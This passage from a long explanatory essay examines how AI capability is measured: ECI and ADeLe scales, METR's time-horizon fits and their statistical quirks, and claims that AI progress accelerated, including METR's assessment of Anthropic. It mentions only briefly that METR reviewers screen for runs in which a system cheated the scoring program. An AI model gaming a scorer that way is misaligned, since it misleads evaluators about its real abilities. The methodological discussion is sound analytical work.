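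Good predictions do not show that the 18 scales have equal steps. The measure depends only on the order of the predictions, so stretching or squeezing them would not change any figure. The results also do not show that these 18 abilities are better than others, since the team found that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as one builds a predictive model on top of it. ADeLe's scales, unlike the ECI's, do not change when new models arrive, which makes comparisons over many years easier to trust. The team has asked for help with a new version, because the first dates from March 2025 and AI has advanced a great deal since.

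### What correlations between benchmarks can establish

High correlations are good evidence that benchmark scores vary together, so a company that has run five benchmarks can often estimate a model's score on a sixth without running it. These estimates are most reliable for models like those already in the data and least reliable for a model whose developer has begun to train for something new.

Correlations provide almost no evidence about units. Suppose three successive models score 10%, 20% and 90% on one benchmark and 50%, 80% and 81% on another. Both benchmarks rank the models identically, so their rank correlation is a perfect 1. But the second gain is seven times the first on one benchmark and one-thirtieth of the first on the other, so progress appears to speed up on one and slow down on the other. The ECI avoids this conflict only by assuming a curve for each benchmark.

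Correlations also don't show what the shared factor is. Burnham describes two possibilities, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want all of them.

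In the deep world, a model with a higher ECI should be better at nearly everything, including tasks nobody has tested, while in the contingent world it should be better only at the things its developer worked to improve. Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Burnham suggests testing models on unusual tasks they could not have been trained on, to see whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

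## Re-analysis of time horizons: human working time as a unit

The unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from models' scores and an assumed curve. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. It times skilled people on each task and then expresses an AI system's capability as a time horizon, usually how long people take on tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

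Time has a true zero and equal units, so a 12-hour horizon is four times as long as a 3-hour one. Whether the system with the longer horizon is also four times as capable depends on how METR estimates horizons from measured human working times, and on how horizons relate to capability.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, grouped by similarity into 79 families. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

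According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times tasks by hiring professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate.

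The AI system then attempts each task six to eight times. METR's reviewers check for runs in which the system cheated the scoring program, and a computer fits this curve to the passes and failures:

*P* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, σ is the logistic curve and log is the natural logarithm. The fit gives a horizon *h* and a slope β for each system. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *P* is 50%. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one task, instead of 16 times.

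The same curve yields a horizon for any other success rate *p*. Setting *P* = *p* and taking log-odds of both sides gives

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β(log *h* − log *t*),

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

For a success rate of 80%, 1/*p* − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h*(1/4)^(1/β).

Two systems with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in reliability. If that horizon is 12 hours, a system with a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, while one with a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply almost exactly that.

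A 12-hour horizon measures how long the task takes a person, not how long the system works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the system can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours. The task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

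Treating the horizon as an amount of capability requires three assumptions:

- Human time tracks how difficult a task is for AI.
- The log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises.
- The horizon is proportional to the capability the reader cares about.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

Longer tasks are harder for AI systems on average, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore came mostly from averaging tasks it always completed with tasks it always failed.

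Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If success depended only on task length and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. They still judge human working time to be a good predictor of difficulty across METR's full range of software tasks. The connection is much weaker in some other kinds of work.

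Because success depends so much on the particular task, a horizon describes a system together with a population of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian define it as the human time at which average success over the population equals 50%. A different selection of two-hour tasks could give the same system a different horizon. Alexander Barry of METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

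### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing log *t* with a flexible curve *f*:

log-odds of success = α − β*f*(log *t*).

Each of the 26 systems has its own ability α, but all share the slope β and the curve *f*, which can bend but cannot decrease. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, and allows for similarities within a family and between repeated attempts.

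The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in METR's collection is barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one, so a small improvement in ability can raise a system's horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

As a hypothetical example, if difficulty rose by 1 unit with each doubling of human time, but by only 0.2 units within the flat stretch, a model would need 0.7 more units of ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, and 3.3 more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so they look the same size on the logarithmic axis of METR's chart.

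A flexible curve nearly always fits existing data better than a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian checked their results on tasks that were not used in the fit. They split the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until each group had served as the test. Both flexible versions predicted better than the straight line in all 12 comparisons, which combined four measures of accuracy with three ways of weighting the tasks.

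The straight-line version in the re-analysis gave every AI system the same slope. It beat METR's usual method, which fits a separate slope to each system, on 11 of the 12 comparisons.

Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these, the new estimate lies outside METR's original 95% interval. The gain in accuracy for any single system was usually too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from pooling them. Estimates for the strongest systems barely changed, so the flat stretch matters mostly for the history of the trend. However, Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than the current ones could also have flat or steep stretches.

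They also found partial support for METR's chart. When they shifted and stretched the abilities α from their own model to fit METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis, the two sets of points almost coincided (*R*² = 0.996). The published chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on the log-odds scale, although some of its labels in minutes are wrong. The heights of the points may be a better guide to whether ability rose steadily than the times written next to them. Using the heights this way still depends on the logistic curve, as with every interval scale of this kind.

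### Why better results can lower a horizon

In a March 2026 study, Barry looked for other choices that affect the results, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. One choice, a penalty on steep slopes in METR's program, had already turned out to be a mistake. Removing it that month cut the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

The oddest result is that better performance on very easy tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

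The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, but real systems occasionally fail them. Each such failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance, but by only 2.3 if the curve gave it a 1 in 10 chance. A few of these failures are enough to make a flatter curve fit best. Because no tasks over 30 hours are included to lower the curve at the other end, the flatter curve also stays above 50% up to longer task lengths.

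Suppose the results on six-hour tasks fix the curve at a success rate of about 60% for that length. Raising the slope from 0.6 to 1 then lowers the 50% horizon from 11.8 hours to 9 and raises the 80% horizon from 1.2 hours to just over 2. These made-up figures nearly match Barry's results, in which the 80% horizon almost doubled.

This is a problem even for people who want only a ranking, because a system that does at least as well as another on every task could receive a shorter 50% horizon. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Thomas Kwa, METR, 2026) describes the same problem at the other end of the curve, where doing better on tasks that a system usually fails can lower its 80% horizon. This can happen because each system's curve is defined by only two numbers, too few to fit its top, middle and bottom separately. Fixing the slope in advance prevents the reversal, because extra successes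 can then only raise *h*.

Barry tried 11 alternatives to the standard fit, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent systems, reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The fit with a single slope for all systems best predicted results on unseen task families, and it estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over 8 hours.

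### Noisy times and a handful of influential tasks

The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but many tasks have only one timing or none.

These errors do not simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are especially likely to have times that are too long, just as the top scorers on an exam are especially likely to have been lucky. A system that passes some of the tasks with inflated times appears to handle longer work than it can.

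To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added extra random noise to the times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. The method is shaky because it extrapolates to noise-free times, which nobody has observed. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon grew by anywhere from 0% to 150%. A cruder check, which shortened every task over 8 hours to 8 hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

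Barry also removed the public tasks, about 15% of the total, because developers might have trained on them. Most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. The difference came almost entirely from the five tasks that METR took from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems, which shows that a few long tasks can greatly change a system's horizon. For example, Opus 4.6 always passed a task about training a small chatbot, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimisation problems, so its results on these tasks are probably genuine.

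| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these estimates lie within METR's reported 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the system was already close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. But the corrections in the table all lower the estimate, so they look more like a bias than random error.

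Another correction raises the estimates. METR counts only successful human attempts, which leaves out the time people spent on tasks they failed to finish. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis published on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, found that accounting for failed attempts increases horizons by 28% to 47%. It is therefore unclear whether the published values are too high or too low overall.

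### Why doubling times are more stable

The same re-analysis tested how errors in the human times affect the trend. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

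If every human task time is too long by a factor *c*, every horizon is too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic axis, the whole trend shifts up by log *c* and its slope stays the same. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an insider would need. If insiders needed a third of the time on every task, horizons measured in insiders' time would be a third as long but would double just as often.

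An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. Suppose the true length of a task is proportional to *t*^*k*, where *t* is the recorded time. The true horizon is then proportional to *h*^*k*, where *h* is the measured horizon, and the true doubling time is the measured one divided by *k*. With *k* = 1.2, a measured doubling time of 196 days would mean a true one of 163 days. This could happen if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, whose times would understate how long an ordinary professional needs. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that can't be tested with the public data, and has asked METR for the information needed.

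The 196-day figure comes from METR's comparison of its old and new suites. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it combined the new estimates with older ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and got the same long-run doubling time as before. This is reassuring, but both calculations used the same early estimates, so a large difference would have been hard to detect.

By May 2026 METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. It has since moved to new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. They put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, roughly half the long-run figure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the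 models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

A change of tasks is one of the few things that can seriously distort a doubling time, because an error in the new human times affects only the recent part of the trend. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or 4.2 months for each. If the new tasks' times were 50% too long compared with the old ones, the real endpoint would be 18 hours and each doubling would have taken 4.8 months. This estimate is much cruder than METR's calculation, but it suggests that an error of that size would make the growth only somewhat slower.

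A stable estimate of past growth is also a weak basis for a forecast. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar results for the past, but their forecasts diverged strongly.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why success falls as tasks get longer. In Ord's model, an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive substance:

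*P* = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

The horizon is then a half-life. An agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 64% of two-hour tasks, because it has to get through two hours in a row, with an 80% chance of success in each. The table compares the success rates this predicts with METR's logistic curve for systems with a 12-hour horizon.

| Human time | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
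|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 93% | 91% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 9% | 20% |

Ord's model also fixes the ratios between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Under this model, a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours could do 10-minute tasks with 99% reliability, whereas the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts that reliability only for tasks of up to about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

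If the model were right, the horizon would have a clear physical meaning. Halving the rate of fatal mistakes would exactly double the horizon, so the ratio of two horizons would be the inverse of the ratio of their error rates. To complete 12-hour tasks 99% of the time, a system would need a 50% horizon of about 828 hours, which is just over six doublings from 12 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 22 months.

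The results for Opus 4.6 do not fit a constant hazard well. Under the standard fit, its 80% horizon was about 10% of its 50% horizon, far below the 32% that a constant hazard predicts. Failures on very easy tasks and noise in the human times both lower this figure. But Barry also fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise, fall or stay constant. Under that fit, the 80% horizon was still only 18% of the 50% horizon, even after the adjustment for noise.

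A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain why the hazard appears to fall as a task goes on, even if agents that survive the first hour become no more careful. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half a half-life of 20 hours. The average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 47% on four-hour tasks and 38% on eight-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to drop from 27% in the first hour to about 5% an hour between the fourth and the eighth, although it is constant within each task. GPT-5's split between tasks it always passed and tasks it always failed suggests that this kind of mixing is common.

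*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines what METR's repeated runs can show about the hazard within individual tasks. Its results assume that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that average success follows METR's logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch counts against the second assumption for mid-strength systems, though less so for the strongest. The paper also notes that a model of mistakes naturally applies to the steps an agent takes, while the data measure tasks by the time a person would need, so applying the model to the data requires some link between the two.

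### Hours or doublings

Even a perfectly measured horizon might not be proportional to capability. Gregory Lewis argues that the time humans need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, a horizon that doubles at regular intervals represents a steady rise in the difficulty a system can manage, and the exponential growth comes from using human working time as the unit.

The simplest case is a combination lock, where each extra digit adds one step of difficulty and multiplies the search time by ten. Someone who tries one combination a second needs up to 17 minutes for three digits, almost 3 hours for four and 28 hours for five. METR would not accept the lock as a long task, because several people could divide up the combinations. But finding the cause of a software fault or the idea behind a proof may involve a similar search that is harder to divide. Similarly, in Hernández-Orallo's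 C-test, each extra bit of difficulty doubles the limit on the search.

Other tasks are long because they repeat similar steps. Converting 200 similar files by hand takes twice as long as converting 100, though no single step is harder. The system has to avoid mistakes for longer, as in Ord's model, so hours are a natural measure of how demanding such tasks are. METR's collection probably contains both kinds of task, so neither account is likely to hold for all of it.

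The test results cannot settle the matter. Suppose difficulty really depends on the square of human time. Replacing *t* with *t*², *h* with *h*² and β with β/2 leaves every predicted success rate exactly as it was:

β(log *h* − log *t*) = (β/2)(log *h*² − log *t*²).

Horizons of 12 and 3 hours have a ratio of 4 when measured in hours and 16 when the hours are squared, and both scales fit the data equally well. Squaring doubles every gap on the logarithmic scale, so the ratio of two gaps stays the same. If the log-linear relation holds, METR's fit therefore supports an interval scale for the logarithm of the horizon. Claiming that a model with a 12-hour horizon is four times as capable as one with a 3-hour horizon requires a separate reason to measure capability in hours.

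Human working time is a practical unit for measuring tasks. Employers pay for work by the hour, and a manager who wants to hand over a week-long project cares whether the system can finish it, regardless of which theory of difficulty is right. Cotra considers human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. People can also check a claim about working time against their own experience, which they can't do with 150 points on an index.

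But how much useful work a system can do depends on how much work there is of each length. Suppose a company has equal numbers of tasks in each of these bands, and a system can do all the tasks up to its horizon but no longer ones.

| Length of task | Number of tasks | Total human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 100 | About 150 hours |
| 2 to 4 hours | 100 | About 300 hours |
| 4 to 8 hours | 100 | About 600 hours |
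| 8 to 16 hours | 100 | About 1,200 hours |

Each doubling of the horizon adds as many tasks as the previous doubling but twice as many hours of work, so progress is steady if the company counts tasks and exponential if it counts hours. If each doubling instead added half as many tasks as the one before, it would add the same number of hours each time, and progress would be steady in hours and slowing in tasks.

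Real systems have no such sharp limit, and people have to check the systems' work and repair failures. Kwa notes that it is not straightforward to estimate how much a system with a given horizon helps someone on a task of a given length. This requires much richer data than test results, such as logs from coding tools or recordings of people's screens.

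## Trend data: claims that AI progress is speeding up

Anyone who says that AI progress has sped up is comparing two slopes. If the best score on a capability index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 129 in the next, the second slope is 1.9 times the first. Changing the index's zero or unit doesn't change this ratio, but an order-preserving rescaling that compresses the upper range can reduce it to 1 or lower.

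| Scale | Start | After one year | After two years | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 100 | 110 | 129 | 1.9 |
| New zero and unit | 0 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Each point worth 4.5% less than the one below it | 0 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| Each point worth 10% less than the one below it | 0 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Progress speeds up in the first two rows, holds steady in the third and slows down in the fourth, although the three models keep the same order in all four. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the slope of the ECI has no meaning on its own, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. That is true only if each point represents the same amount of progress along the whole scale.

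Some comparisons of speed only require scores that rank models correctly. If one company takes 20 months to get from one score to another, and a rival later covers the same range in 10, the rival was twice as fast on any scale that preserves the ranking. But the best models are always reaching scores that no earlier model reached, so a claim that the frontier has sped up compares different ranges. That comparison needs an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability.

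### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The earlier rate is less certain because it relies on data going back to December 2021, and Epoch advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

Epoch AI also points to a similar change in METR's time horizons, which sped up by 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for the ECI. But if one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 5 ECI points, the ECI's change from 8 to 15 points a year implies a change from 1.6 to 3 doublings a year, so horizons should also have sped up by almost 90%. Noise and different starting dates may explain the gap. If they don't, at least one of the two is not a linear measure of the capability they are supposed to share.

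Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. It covers the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code. Epoch tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated both steps.

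Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI has also published rates of improvement of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The broad conclusion held when the analysts filled in the gaps between releases so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

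WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on that set-up in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. But the WeirdML data included only about a year from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

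This is good evidence that the three measures left their earlier trends. It is weaker evidence about capability, because the analysts tested the shape of each trend on a scale they had already chosen. For example, they used the logarithm of the time horizon, but a horizon that doubles at a constant rate is already accelerating when measured in hours. The mathematics index shares benchmarks with the ECI, so the two do not confirm each other independently. The analysts also scaled WeirdML with a logistic curve and found no acceleration, so the curve does not produce one in every data set.

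### Could both measures share one artefact?

Gregory Lewis offers a rival explanation. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, most of them on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks, and about twice as sharply once he removed the fitting program's penalty on extreme values. The index may therefore have begun to give more weight to the skills of reasoning models just as those models arrived.

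METR's tasks could produce a similar effect. They include both very short software actions and longer tasks that require many such actions in a row. Small differences in reliability on each step compound over many steps, so the longer tasks should separate models more sharply. METR's formula has no term for this. Lewis observes that the trend bends at about the point where models have finished the short actions and moved on to the longer tasks.

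If Lewis is right, the ECI and time horizons do not corroborate each other, because both began using reasoning tests on reasoning models at about the same time. The WeirdML result also fits his explanation, since WeirdML is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. Lewis thinks the bend in the mathematics index is smaller than in the ECI, as his explanation predicts, but admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

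Benchmarks with steeper slopes would not by themselves make the ECI accelerate, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope. The acceleration would be an artefact only if the fit underestimates the slopes of newer benchmarks or the index has begun to measure something different.

A rough calculation suggests that underestimated slopes explain only part of the acceleration. If the new benchmarks' slopes are twice as steep as the old ones', but the fit treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it overstates recent gains by a third. Correcting for this would lower the acceleration from 1.9 to about 1.4. A change in what the index measures could account for the rest. In that case, reasoning ability may really have improved quickly, but it would be a mistake to call this a gain in general capability.

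Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis of time horizons produced ability estimates that closely matched METR's published trend, so the flat stretch they found probably did not cause the bend. But this does not settle the matter, because they also assumed that all tasks separate systems equally sharply, which Lewis disputes.

New data could help to tell the two explanations apart.

| Test | If general capability sped up | If the benchmarks caused the bend |
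|---|---|---|
| Run old and new models on one fixed set of tasks that separate models equally sharply | The bend remains | The bend shrinks or disappears |
| Refit time horizons without the very short software actions | The bend remains | The bend shrinks or disappears |
| Track work that is hard to check automatically and that developers have not trained for | Progress speeds up there too | Progress is steady there |

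The first test would be the most informative, but it requires running older models on many benchmarks that they haven't been tested on. The second has a floor problem, because the oldest models fail nearly all of the longer tasks. The third could distinguish a general speed-up from one limited to mathematics and code, which would still be real.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A newer claim, about Anthropic alone, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's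 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to the online note *Epoch AI*, the AECI is fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

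| Estimate | Recent rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth of the AECI under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, part of the speed-up would come from an error in the baseline.

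The choice of baseline also matters because March 2024 is a month before Epoch's estimated change of pace. METR therefore compared the past year with a period that was already fast by earlier standards. A baseline of 2022 and 2023 would probably have given a larger ratio.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump much less plausible.

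The 95% interval covers uncertainty about growth on the AECI scale, but not the possibility that a one-point gain near the top of the scale represents less added capability than a one-point gain lower down. Lewis's worry also applies, because Anthropic writes most of the benchmarks and presumably adds harder ones as its models improve.

METR also had evidence from interviews and records of AI use, which can support a claim of faster research without relying on the index. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

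Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind METR's assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic has sped up than that the speedup factor is close to two.

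According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This leaves out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks and presents the slope of an index as the speed of a whole company's AI development.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) describes an internal capability index that rose steadily, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

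The two companies may be progressing differently, but their indices are not enough to establish this, because each company chose its own benchmarks and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve upwards on another. Running both companies' models on both indices would show how much of the difference comes from the tests.

A steady index is also compatible with AI contributing to research. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to maintain its pace, and AI could be supplying the increase. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

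### Computing power as a unit

Some researchers measure progress in training compute instead of test points, by asking how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model. If last year's methods would need ten times the compute to reach this year's score, the new methods count as a tenfold increase in compute. This comparison relies only on two scores being equal, so any order-preserving rescaling of the index leaves the result unchanged.

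Ho and colleagues estimate that training methods have recently become about six times as efficient each year. Converting score gains into equivalent increases in compute can also test whether an index has equal steps. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points with fixed methods, the gains of 10 and 19 points in the opening example are worth 100 times and about 6,300 times the compute. Measured in tenfold increases, the second gain is still 1.9 times the first. But if a tenfold increase adds 9.5 points above a score of 110, both gains are worth 100 times the compute, and progress is steady.

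These conversions require an estimate of how the old methods would perform with budgets they have never been tested with. They also assume that one multiplier describes an improvement at every scale, though a new method may help large models much more than small ones. Finally, they assume that equal scores mean equal capability, which is false if developers have tuned the newer model to the benchmarks.

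The compute figures also have to be right. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. An outsider who relied on them would attribute too much of Anthropic's progress to compute and too little to better methods. Even with accurate figures, the unit measures how much compute a gain would take, and ten times the compute need not mean ten times the capability.

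Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses this approach to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She treats capability as "effective compute", *E* = *M* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *M* the multiplier from better methods. The growth rates of the logarithms add:

*g*(*E*) = *g*(*M*) + *g*(*C*).

If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, better methods have to supply all of the increase. Their growth rate must then rise by a factor of

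2 + *g*(*C*)/*g*(*M*),

using the old rates. The factor is 3 if compute and methods used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as methods. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays the same, speeding up progress 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she suggests about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

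The result depends heavily on how much total progress has sped up. If compute and methods contributed equally and total progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, methods are improving 1.8 times as fast, and the required increase in labour falls from 9 times to about 3 times. Cotra also has to assume that equal steps on the AECI represent equal multiples of effective compute. The staff reports give her conclusion some support, but staff may misjudge how much AI helps them.

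A change of unit can also make an acceleration look larger. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold speed-up. Researchers often model loss as falling towards a floor, with each further drop requiring more compute. If the gap to that floor were on average a third smaller for the recent models, progress measured in orders of magnitude of compute would have sped up more than tenfold.

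Progress can also be measured in money, a unit from outside the benchmarks. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Revenue has a true zero and equal units, but growth in the total can speed up even if no company's growth does. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share grows. For example, if two companies start with 90% and 10% of revenue and grow at constant rates of 3.5 and 10 times a year, their total grows 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third.

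### Decisions that depend on a slope

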